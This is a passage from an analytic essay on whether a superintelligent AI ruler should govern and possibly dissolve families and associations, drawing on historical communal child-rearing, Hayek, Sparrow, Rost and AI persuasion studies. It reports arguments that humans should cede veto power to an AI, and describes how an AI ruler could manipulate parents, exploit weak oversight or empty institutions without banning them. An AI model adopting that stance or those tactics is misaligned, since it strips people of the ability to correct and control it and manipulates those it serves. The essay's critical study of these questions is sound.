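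In the June 2026 essay on handoff, Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Developers can train an AI to have moral aims, whereas evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce. A superintelligent system could also answer questions that human governments can't, such as how to stop a small group from using some future weapon against everyone, and it could respond to threats that develop before a cabinet can meet. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would already make better decisions than most presidents if it were coherent enough to hold the job.

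The history of planned abolition could even support handing power to an AI. Almost every past society tortured prisoners, started needless wars or oppressed people for their race or sex, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. The people who removed Aboriginal children and those who banned abortion in 1936 were human, and a wiser judge might have stopped them.

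Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping humans in charge with AI systems as advisers, because people ignore advice they dislike. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. People have also tended to correct the mistakes they didn't mind correcting, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be the ones they would most resist correcting. On this view, letting humans veto a superintelligent AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

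The essay sets six conditions for handing most critical decisions to an AI. There must be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden goals. It must be good at philosophy, which includes holding some moral views that people don't hold. It must be willing to revise its values but otherwise have stable preferences. It must be intelligent enough for the decisions it will make, and must first have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company.

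Bentham's Bulldog gives three answers to the worry that handoff would disenfranchise humans. First, most future minds will probably be digital, so keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than handoff would, perhaps billions for each human. Second, humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Third, voting may matter mainly because it leads to good decisions. We already elect representatives to decide for us, and few people object that children can't vote.

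The offer to let humans keep the solar system matters most for families. If humans keep it, no AI will decide whether children on Earth live in public homes, and the argument for handoff doesn't support the kind of AI ruler considered here. But the essay treats this as one possible deal, not as a condition. It also suggests giving digital minds the vote, which could have the opposite effect, because they might live on Earth too and outnumber everyone else there.

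The comparison with elected representatives is weaker, since voters can remove a representative. Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process something like a constitutional convention. If people could use that process routinely, the AI would not be a ruler, and much of the objection to it would no longer apply.

The chess comparison is also incomplete, because Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning, and chess pieces have no feelings about where a player moves them. A mother who refuses to give up her baby may be wrong about what is best for the baby, but her distress and the baby's are still part of the result.

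### Why the attempts failed

The historical failures had at least six causes, and a more capable ruler would avoid only some of them.

| Cause | Case that shows it | Would more intelligence and wealth remove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Soviet canteens and creches that closed in the early 1920s | Yes, almost entirely | A rich state could have kept them open |
| Ignorance of effects | Kibbutz founders who did not foresee how communal sleeping would affect infants | It would reduce it | Research finds some effects early, but others take decades to appear |
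| Opposition from parents and members | Peasants who opposed the 1926 code; kibbutz mothers who wanted their children home | It would reduce it | Money can settle a dispute over a cow, but not one over a baby |
| Rulers' own interests | Noyes's and Muehl's access to girls; Stalin's wish for more births | No | This depends on what a ruler wants, not on how clever it is |
| Force | Chinese officials who took cooking pots and withheld meals | No, and it could make it worse | People would find it harder to resist or get away |
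| Irreversibility | The habit of not joining that outlasted communism | It would reduce it | A ruler can rebuild a clubhouse but can't give back a childhood |

Even the row on poverty is complicated, because wealth can also weaken communal living. More money would have kept the Soviet creches open, but in the kibbutzim it helped to end communal sleeping, because members could afford bedrooms for their children. People in a rich society have more choice about how to live, and many choose to live with their families.

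A ruler could buy off some of the opposition. A generous government could have paid Soviet peasants for the cow they might lose in a son's divorce. But many kibbutz mothers wanted their babies with them at night even though they had plenty of food, trained caregivers and a vote. A clever ruler would have predicted this, and might have dropped the plan or persuaded the mothers to want something else, though persuasion on that scale would raise problems of its own.

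Supporters of handoff would say that the row on rulers' interests restates their condition that the AI must have no hidden goals. They are right about Noyes and Muehl, since an AI has no sexual interest in anyone. Stalin's wish for more births is a harder case, because a ruler might share it out of kindness. An AI that maximised total well-being would have a reason to press women to have children even if it did not need workers or soldiers, since each extra person with a good life adds to the total.

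An able ruler would probably need much less violence than Mao's officials used. But the canteens were so dangerous mainly because families had no pots, grain or kitchen to go back to when the food ran out. A gentle ruler could still leave people without a fallback, and it may see no need for one if it is confident that its service will never fail.

### Could an AI know enough?

The classic argument against central planning is that no planner can collect all the knowledge an economy depends on in time to use it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much of this knowledge is about particular times and places and is scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent, for example, knows which boat is sailing half empty this week. Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make the decisions.

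Families also depend on this sort of knowledge. A father knows that his daughter goes quiet when she is ill and eats carrots only if they are raw.

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), extended the argument beyond economics to planned villages, cities and farms. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), saw the book as the last stage of a long campaign by economists of Hayek's Austrian school against central planning. But Scott blamed more than ignorance. He thought a full disaster needed four elements (quoted in Eliason): a state that simplifies society so that it can administer it, great faith in scientific planning among its leaders, the power to impose their plans, and a "weakened or prostrate civil society" that can't resist (quoted in *high modernism and expert knowledge*, 2010).

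An AI ruler might not need to sort children into a few categories, as a ministry does, because it could keep a separate file on every child. It might also be more modest about its plans than the planners of the 1950s were. But it would have at least as much power as they did, and abolishing families, churches and unions would itself weaken civil society.

AI companies also disagree about Hayek. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in DBx (2026), one of them, Thinking Machines, argued that central planning fails because productive knowledge is local, short-lived and hard to put into words, "not because of insufficient intelligence."

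*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the best reply. It argues that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning know-how into transferable data and by letting one decision-maker process far more data at once. Its early examples include Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters in the 1980s used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

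Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers, each of whom runs something like a café. Let *K* be the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let α be the share of the ordinary, uncoordinated value that the manager could produce without headquarters. If local knowledge can travel, and the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

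λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.5. If headquarters can process only 20 of them, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 7.6 before central ownership is sure to be better. If it can process all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. More processing power makes central control worthwhile in many more cases.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, or where people's preferences are unusual, and that people may want a human being to make certain decisions. All three limits arise often in family life. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the first two to shrink as AI improves, and this seems likely.

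Their model also supports an argument for families that they don't make. Managers have to put effort into learning about their neighbourhood, and they put in less when someone else owns the café. Similarly, parents learn what a baby's cries mean because the baby is theirs to look after. If a ruler copied everything a mother knew and then moved her child to a public home, the ruler's information would soon be out of date, and somebody else would have to start learning. But a machine that watched the child constantly might learn faster than she did. So this argument is much weaker against an AI than it was against Diushen's children's towns, and it isn't enough by itself to justify keeping families.

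### What people learn only by trying it

Some facts can't be collected because they don't exist yet. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, the portable cassette player Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but people came to want one partly because it existed. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* makes a similar claim about prices, describing them as guesses that buyers and sellers test by bargaining.

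The Cosmos Institute essay also argues, less convincingly, that a machine can never read a situation as a person inside it can, as when a bank manager senses that a borrower is hiding something. The essay acknowledges that people used to say the same about driving, and cars now drive themselves. The Walkman example is a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on a weakness of AI. Even a perfect mind reader in 1978 would not have found a wish for a Walkman in most people's minds.

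A planner of family life would face the same difficulty. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Miya Perry (2023) draws on her work as a psychology researcher to argue that what people call their values depends heavily on their surroundings, so anyone in a sufficiently new environment will be surprised by their own behaviour. The kibbutz founders sincerely wanted communal sleeping, and asking them would not have revealed that many of their daughters, who grew up with it, would find it unbearable once they had babies of their own. Nor would asking Oneida's founders have revealed that some of the strongest opponents of complex marriage would be young people who had known nothing else.

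A very capable AI might still predict such reactions. People predict how others will feel in unfamiliar situations, and an AI could do this far better. But somebody would have to know when to trust the prediction, and the usual way to find out is to try the arrangement on a small scale.

An invented example shows when a ruler would choose to run a trial. Suppose public homes would affect five generations. Each generation gains 10 points of well-being if the ruler is right about the homes and loses 50 if it is wrong. The ruler could move every child into them now, with or without a way to go back after one generation. Or it could use the first generation for a trial too small to affect the total, and adopt the homes only if the trial goes well.

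| Policy | Expected total if the ruler is 90% sure | Expected total if it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Move everyone now, with no way back | 20 | 47 |
| Run a small trial first | 36 | 39.6 |
| Move everyone now, and go back if it fails | 40 | 49 |

At 90% confidence, the trial is much better than an irreversible change. Above about 96%, a welfare maximiser would skip the trial, because waiting would deprive the first generation of a benefit it would almost certainly have had. A more intelligent ruler will usually be more confident, and its confidence may be justified. But a more confident ruler will run fewer trials, so people will have fewer chances to see its confidence tested.

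The best policy in the table is the one that can be reversed, but it may be hard to keep it reversible. After one generation of public homes, no young parent would remember being brought up in a family. If the ruler had moved every child at once, there would also be no children raised in families to compare with those raised in the homes. Researchers could measure the effect of communal sleeping only because some kibbutzim had already given it up.

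Small trials have a further weakness. The first people to try a public home would be volunteers with relatives and ordinary families nearby. Their results might not hold in a country where everyone had to use the homes and there was nowhere else to go.

### Living at a ruler's mercy

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even if the ruler really did know best, its rule would be a disaster, because people would no longer be free. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices as they please, whether or not they ever do. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the dog can do so only because the owner allows it.

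Being dominated can change how people behave even if nobody interferes with them. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. The slave still tries to please the master because he knows that the master could interfere. Parents under an AI ruler that could take their children might likewise raise them in ways they thought it would approve of. To the ruler, these families would then appear contented and in no need of interference.

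Sparrow considers two replies. The AI might always ask people what they want before it acts. He answers that a government has to do more than listen. If it fails to convince its citizens, they must be able to stop it, and in the last resort to overthrow it, which nobody could do to a superintelligence. Alternatively, its designers might make it incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that they could, and he worries that an AI with fixed motives would hold on to a picture of people's interests that they no longer shared. (Bentham's Bulldog wants an AI whose values can change, which has the opposite risk. How to choose between fixed rules and moral learning is a problem for the system's designers.)

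Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who could interfere whenever he liked. Anyone who would be glad if a good God existed must therefore think that some domination is acceptable. Luck also imagines a future in which humanity, grown decadent and fearful, plans a first strike on any alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to building one. An AI that could stop this would be better than one that had to obey. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to step in for the right reasons. In his example, a good AI would not interfere with a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but would stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

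Luck is right that somebody should be able to stop the parent with the cigarette. But a court and a police officer can already do that, and other people can overrule them if they get it wrong, so the example supports letting someone override a parent but not a ruler whose decisions can't be appealed. His galactic example does need something stronger than humanity, but it's very unlike anything that happens in families. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right sort of agent to hold such power.

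The republican argument also applies to families, because parents dominate their children. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who accepts this but argues that removing all of a parent's unchecked power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She wants parents to dominate as little as good care allows. An AI ruler might use the argument to justify public homes, which would free children from their parents but put them in the ruler's power. A teacher, an aunt or a judge may intervene when a father is cruel, but they might be unable to stop a cruel ruler.

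Sparrow and Bentham's Bulldog are closer than they seem. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and Bentham's Bulldog agrees that losing political power is bad. They disagree about how much benefit would justify that loss. Many people would accept handoff if it really would benefit billions of beings for each human who lost influence. The same reasoning would give much less support if the gain were a few points of well-being for children in one country, as in the example of the public homes.

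In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) examines a milder arrangement than an AI ruler, in which a superintelligent system has a limited mandate and humans can legally suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its authority. Rost assumes that the system honestly tries to do its job. He applies six tests that people use to judge unelected bodies such as central banks, and finds structural failures on four.

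- Citizens couldn't follow its reasons, so they couldn't judge whether its decisions were justified.
- They would have a legal right to overrule it but might lack the practical ability.
- Its mandate would keep growing, because it would do each new task better than the body that had done it before.
- If it broke down, everything that relied on it would break down too.

Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that the first two need new political theory. The other tests, on whether people could hold the system to account and correct it, depend more on technical progress.

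A central bank can keep its reasoning fairly secret and still be under control, because legislators can see whether prices are rising and can replace its governor. But Rost argues that several checks would fail together under an AI that far surpasses its overseers, since each check needs somebody who can tell whether the AI is doing well. This would be especially serious for families, because parents would have to show a court that their child was better off at home, using evidence that only the ruler could interpret.

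Rost considers the objection that tests from democratic theory are bound to reject a superintelligent ruler, and answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That answer is fair, but his argument is partly circular in another way. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is already too wide for oversight to work, so oversight fails there by definition. It is uncertain how soon AI will open such a gap, and whether people could use other AIs to help them judge an AI ruler.

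Writers on both sides have considered using several AIs. Rost thinks a group of systems checking one another might prevent a single failure from spreading. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could hand over power only if models from rival companies agreed on a plan and investigators found no collusion. This would guard against one company's private agenda, but it would do less to prevent a mistake that all the models shared. Models trained on much the same books and websites could easily share a mistake about families.

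In *All Watched Over*, Barak objects that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. He also warns that governments have often used real dangers to take away people's freedom. There were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, but he thinks the danger didn't justify the loss of liberty. Child abuse is also a real danger, and a ruler could use it to justify taking away freedom.

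Bentham's Bulldog could reply that checks and balances suit rulers who are no wiser than the people checking them. This is a reasonable point about the quality of individual decisions. But somebody has to establish that the AI is wiser, and keep checking as the AI changes. If people have given up their power to refuse, they can do little if they find that it isn't.

Perry adds that people may lose the habit of deciding. She gives the trivial example of a driver stuck behind a self-driving car that could legally turn right at a red light but drives too cautiously to do so. She fears a life made up of such moments, in which people can see what they want to do and can't do it. Bentham's Bulldog would probably accept a good deal of such frustration to avoid a moral catastrophe. But parents who could no longer decide how to bring up their children would lose one of the largest responsibilities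 most people ever have.

### How far the record can be trusted

The historical evidence is thin. Suppose the Soviet state, the kibbutzim, Oneida and Muehl's commune were four fair, independent trials of raising children outside the family, and that all four count as failures because they broke up or gave up the practice. Even if such attempts succeeded half the time, four failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time. The four were not independent, since the Bolsheviks and the kibbutz founders took many of their ideas from the same socialist tradition. The practice also lasted about 70 years in the kibbutzim, so it is not obvious that it failed there.

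The Soviet and kibbutz cases are also misleading in opposite directions. War and famine made Soviet children's homes worse than those of a rich and peaceful country would be. Kibbutz members were willing, and parents lived a short walk from their children, so the kibbutzim probably did better than a compulsory system would. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so averaging the two cases would be meaningless.

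The communes can't show how a state would behave, because members of a kibbutz could leave or outvote those who wanted to keep the children's houses. The Soviet and Chinese cases are a better guide to what happens when people can't refuse, but those governments had purposes that a benevolent ruler would not share. No case combines a kind ruler, great wealth and compulsion, the combination that matters here.

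Evidence about past rulers probably applies least to an AI, because they were all human and an AI might lack their vices or have new ones. Evidence about children is more useful, because a baby in a public home would have much the same needs whoever governed the country. The Bucharest trial gives good reason to think that babies need a few adults who stay. But the institutions in that trial relied on tired people working in shifts. A future ruler might give each child a machine that was always there, and no comparable trial has tested whether an infant could form a secure attachment to one.

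## Could an AI ruler dissolve families and associations without banning them?

A ruler able to give every child a tireless mechanical carer could offer it free and keep improving it, without taking any child from its parents. Families and associations might then shrink over time without a ban, through substitution or persuasion. Substitution means that a better service leaves the institution with less to do, which the Soviet state attempted with its canteens and creches. Persuasion means that the institution's members come to want something else.

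### How a free service can empty a club

Offering a substitute can close an association that most of its members would rather have kept. Suppose 40 families run a playgroup and split the hall's rent of £1,200 a month equally, so each pays £30. The ruler then opens an excellent free playgroup next door. Ten families would pay up to £20 a month to stay in the old one, ten up to £35, ten up to £50 and ten up to £100. The first ten leave, which raises the rent to £40 for each remaining family. The second ten then leave, which raises it to £60, and the third ten follow. The last ten would have to pay £120 each, so they leave too and the playgroup closes, although 30 of the 40 families would have kept paying £30.

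| Families in the old playgroup | Each family's share of the rent | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | £30 | The ten who would pay up to £20 |
| 30 | £40 | The ten who would pay up to £35 |
| 20 | £60 | The ten who would pay up to £50 |
| 10 | £120 | The ten who would pay up to £100 |

Every family leaves by its own choice, and the playgroup closes. Together, the 40 families would have paid up to £2,050 a month for a playgroup that cost £1,200. They could have saved it by charging the keenest families more. Fees of £15, £25, £30 and £50 would have covered the rent and left every family better off than it would be next door. But the families would have had to find out who cared most, and any of them could have paid less by pretending not to care.

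A ruler that noticed this loss could prevent it by paying part of the rent. It would have more trouble measuring what people lose when they stop running things together.

### Tocqueville's mild despotism

That loss worried Tocqueville. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a government that foresees its citizens' needs and manages their affairs so thoroughly that they stop doing much for themselves or each other. He expected that the more a government did in place of associations, the more people would lose the idea of forming them, and the more they would need the government to do.

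Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* applies this fear to AI. Teachers and parents also guide people's thinking, but the essay points out that a good teacher prepares students to manage alone, whereas Tocqueville's government is content for people to need it forever. The essay also argues that AI could combine two dangers Tocqueville treated separately, a state that runs people's affairs and a majority that shapes their opinions. This would be especially true of an AI ruler, which might both run the public nursery and advise parents about using it.

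The essay's main example is an invented journalist who relies on an AI until she writes the same stories as her rivals. Places where governments have expanded public services provide better evidence of whether those services weaken associations.

### Churches and the New Deal

President Roosevelt's New Deal, which began in 1933, greatly increased American public relief. *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2005) used the yearbooks of six Protestant denominations to study how churches responded. Adjusted for inflation, the churches' yearly spending on anything beyond their own running costs fell from $3.27 per member in 1929–32 to $2.30 in 1933–39. The Depression alone doesn't explain the timing, since this spending held fairly steady until 1933.

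Poorer states might have received more relief and also had less to give to churches, so Gruber and Hungerman looked for differences in relief that had little to do with need. States tended to get more if their congressmen on the House Appropriations Committee had served longer. When the committee's chairman, James Buchanan of Texas, died suddenly in 1937, relief spending in Texas fell by 15% the next year, compared with about 2.5% in other states. From such differences, they estimated that each extra dollar of relief reduced church charity by 2.9 cents.

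Relief averaged about $2 billion a year, and church charity had been about $180 million, so the churches' loss was large compared with what they had been giving:

0.029 × $2,000 million = $58 million

$58 million ÷ $180 million ≈ 32%

The New Deal therefore displaced nearly a third of church charity, but each dollar of relief still raised total aid by about 97 cents. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the church figures include foreign missions and leave out Catholics and unpaid help. A second method, based on how easily states could borrow, put the loss of church charity at about 6 cents per dollar of relief, rather than 3.

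The churches lost some of their charitable work, but they did not empty, because people had other reasons to go. Gallup found that 73% of Americans belonged to a church or other congregation in 1937, and the share stayed near 70% for about six decades. Substitution is probably more dangerous to an association that does only one thing, like the playgroup.

Public help can also hold a family together. *The real Depression* (Greene, 2016) describes how Greene's great-grandfather, a miner, sent two of his sisters to an orphanage soon after the First World War because he couldn't afford to keep them. The orphanage refused a third sister because she was chronically ill.

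### The Nordic welfare states

The Nordic countries have some of the highest rates of association membership in Europe. If Tocqueville was right, they should have few associations, because their governments provide so much. Around two thirds of employees in Sweden and Denmark belong to a union, and about half in Norway, compared with a tenth in the United States. Wim van Oorschot and Wil Arts compared European countries in 2005 and found little support for the idea that generous welfare states weaken social ties.

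Part of the explanation is that Nordic governments often work through associations, as Berger and Neuhaus recommended. In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, funds linked to unions run unemployment insurance with help from the state, which gives workers a reason to join. After the Swedish government made this insurance more expensive in 2007, union membership dropped from 77% of employees in 2006 to 71% in 2008. So government money can support associations, but those that rely on it are vulnerable if the government withdraws it.

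Nordic families also still help each other. Martina Brandt and colleagues reported in 2009 that adults in northern Europe were more likely than those in the south to help their parents with tasks like shopping and paperwork, but less likely to give them intensive physical care. Public services seem to have taken over the most demanding care and left families with the rest, although other differences between northern and southern Europe could also explain the pattern.

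### A ruler that does not need its citizens

Nordic governments depend on their citizens for taxes, work and votes, and an AI ruler might not. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of dependence does much to keep economies and states serving human interests. Firms have to attract workers and customers. States have extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. If AI systems do the work instead, firms and states are under less pressure to treat people well, even if no AI is plotting against anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

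They also warn that an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could make people more dependent on a government that no longer needs to tax their earnings.

An AI ruler could weaken a union without banning it. Strikes work because employers need their workers. Once machines can do their jobs, the ruler might still pay workers more than their union ever won, and they would have little reason to attend its meetings. If the ruler later cut the payments, striking would no longer put pressure on it, and the workers would no longer have a working union to organise a protest.

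Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has large oil revenues, a stable democracy and plenty of associations. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so it can't show what would happen if a state needed almost nothing from its people.

The argument is also weaker against a ruler that sincerely cares about people, because such a ruler would treat them well without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture full of AI advisers, therapists and romantic partners is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to change course if it turned out badly.

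### AI companions

AI might substitute even for friends. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it can supply patience and affection without limit, while people run short of both. In a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI for company must also have had a close human friend.

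Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey can't show why. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may keep them from meeting others, or something else may cause both. A better test would be to give AI companions to some teenagers at random and follow everyone for several years.

The study's most useful finding for associations was that young people with no friends, online or in person, were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers accounted for how well they got on with their parents. Teenagers can meet such adults at churches, sports clubs and youth groups. If these closed because an AI offered better coaching, teenagers might lose the chance to meet these adults, even though they hadn't joined for that reason.

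Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Most people have relatives they would never confide in, so this finding is less alarming than it sounds.

### Talking people out of an institution

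An AI ruler could also try to change what people want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems and people arguing for policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

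The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims, about 37 in each conversation. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

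Covert persuasion worked much less well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and his colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world.

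An AI ruler could get around this obstacle by requiring every couple to discuss public homes with it before registering a birth, and by repeating the conversation before its effect wore off. The subject would come up often anyway, because new parents need so much advice.

People may also resist an AI ruler less than a human official. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants chatted with a language model about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who thought they were talking to a person. They saw little point in arguing with something whose mind they couldn't change. An AI that nobody could overrule might discourage argument even more.

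However, opinions about exercise or economic policy are much easier to change than a mother's wish to have her baby near her. Kibbutz mothers lived for decades among neighbours who believed in communal sleeping, and many still wanted their children to sleep at home. A ruler might have more success making parents doubt themselves. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but that attempts to make them more confident failed. If this applies to family life, a ruler could weaken parents' trust in their own judgment more easily than it could make them love the public homes.

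Requiring the ruler to be truthful would help only partly. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories, but did so far less when told to use only accurate information. But a ruler could make the case against families without false information, by quoting accurate figures on violence at home and leaving out the abuse in institutions.

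### Choice or dependence?

When people leave an institution freely, the result is often good. The share of elderly American widows living alone rose from 18% in 1940 to 62% in 1990. Kathleen McGarry and Robert Schoeni (2000) found that rising incomes, especially from public pensions, explained nearly half of the increase. Many widows had apparently lived with their children because they couldn't afford a home of their own. A government that cut pensions to make widows move back in with their children would keep more families living together but leave their members worse off.

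Even when people leave an association freely, their leaving can be a loss, as it was for the playgroup. It can also harm people who had no say in it. A union may raise wages for workers who don't belong to it, and associations that can organise opposition to a ruler protect everyone. One member's leaving barely reduces that protection, so hardly anyone will stay just to preserve it, and it can disappear even though nobody wanted it to.

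It is harder to tell whether a choice was free in the first place. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. One way to check is to tell people what the ruler is trying to do and see whether they still agree. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 issues tested, while a simple label had little effect. If parents stopped wanting a public home once they learned that the ruler had been promoting it, their earlier wish would be poor evidence of a free choice. But this check can mislead, because people sometimes reject a good argument when they distrust whoever made it.

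Someone who grew up in a public home might sincerely prefer it and still pass this check. That preference would come from their upbringing, but so does most people's preference for families, so this alone is no reason to dismiss it. It would count for more if they had seen both ways of living and could afford either. A ruler that offered children free places in public homes, but gave no help to parents who kept their child, would be giving parents a financial reason to choose the home.

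Dependence can also develop without anyone planning it. If most children lived in public homes, builders would stop including children's bedrooms and employers would expect parents to work evenings. A couple who wanted their child at home would then need a larger flat, as the families at Baram did, and a different job.

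## What should an AI ruler be forbidden to override?

A ban on closing clubs would not have saved the playgroup, because the ruler emptied it without closing it. A ban on interfering with families would leave children in violent homes. Whoever sets limits for an AI ruler has to decide which of its acts to restrict, and whether to protect groups or the people in them.

Choosing what to forbid is hard because states and groups both oppress people. Levy (2016), in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas*, divides liberals into two camps. Pluralists mainly fear the central state, and value churches, towns and associations as a defence against it. Rationalists mainly fear local tyrants, such as fathers and priests, and want the state's uniform laws to restrain them. Levy thinks each camp overlooks the oppression that the other fears. Tocqueville understood associations but thought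 men's authority over women in the family was natural. John Stuart Mill saw the harm in the Victorian family but not in the British Empire. The historian Lord Acton feared central power so much that he thought Lincoln's government threatened liberty more than slavery in the Southern states did, though he knew slavery was evil.

Levy leans towards the pluralists, but he argues that no theory can combine the virtues of both camps. At most, he hopes that states and groups will keep each other in check. A union or a church could do little to check an AI ruler, so the ruler would need limits from somewhere else.

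The state may also contribute to oppression within a group, as Zucker (2022) argues in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*. For example, if a woman's residence permit depends on her marriage, she may be unable to leave her husband even if their church allows it. A ruler could help her by changing its own law, without interfering with the church.

Four rules are worth comparing:

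- *Exit.* The ruler may protect anyone from force, and must keep it possible for members to leave their group. It may not forbid or reform a group that people are free to leave.
- *Subsidiarity.* The ruler may not take over what a person, family or association can do for itself. It should help a smaller body that is struggling, and take over only what that body cannot do.
- *Proportionality.* The ruler may override a family or group only if it proves serious harm to a particular person, uses the least intrusive measure that would work, submits to independent review, and aims to reunite any family it separates.
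- *Discretion.* The ruler may override any family or group whenever it expects this to increase total welfare.

### Exit

The American philosopher Robert Nozick began *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by claiming that individuals have rights, and that "there are things no person or group may do to them". He wanted a minimal state that would protect people from force, theft and fraud, and leave them to form whatever communities they liked. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought people differ too much for any one community to be ideal for everyone. The communities didn't have to be libertarian, so a kibbutz could abolish private property among its members as long as they were free to leave.

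The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives communities even more independence. He thinks freedom means being able to live by one's conscience, and that a group's members are free if they can leave. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas objects that even Nozick's minimal state would spoil the variety it was supposed to protect. That worry would be more serious if an AI ruler were protecting that variety.

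The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued against this kind of view in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), on the grounds that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many communities girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn to put other people's wishes first. Young children can't leave at all. Nozick saw part of the problem and wrote that children must somehow learn about other ways of living, but Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that he did not work out how.

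Kukathas answers that leaving a group can be "extremely costly" and still be free, in a passage that the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience* quotes. He also thinks that requiring groups to teach members to question their beliefs would force a way of life on people who reject it. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, also want to protect conscience but argue that his theory doesn't protect it well enough. For instance, a believer who doubts one doctrine may have to choose between keeping quiet and losing everyone she knows.

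The cost of leaving also affects what a ruler can learn from the fact that people stay. In Nozick's model, a community is ideal for its members if none of them can think of a better one that would last. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that outside the model, people may stay only because leaving is too expensive. Let *V* be the value of a member's life in the group, *A* the value of the best life outside, and *L* the cost of leaving. The member stays if

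*V* ≥ *A* − *L*

If *V* is 4, *A* is 7 and *L* is 5, she stays, although she would be better off outside if *L* were 0. If the ruler lowered *L* to 1, she would leave. A rich ruler could therefore help people leave by giving them a home and an income, without changing the group's rules. This answers much of Okin's objection for adults, although money can't replace relatives who refuse to speak to someone who has left. It doesn't help a baby, who needs another person to decide when to leave.

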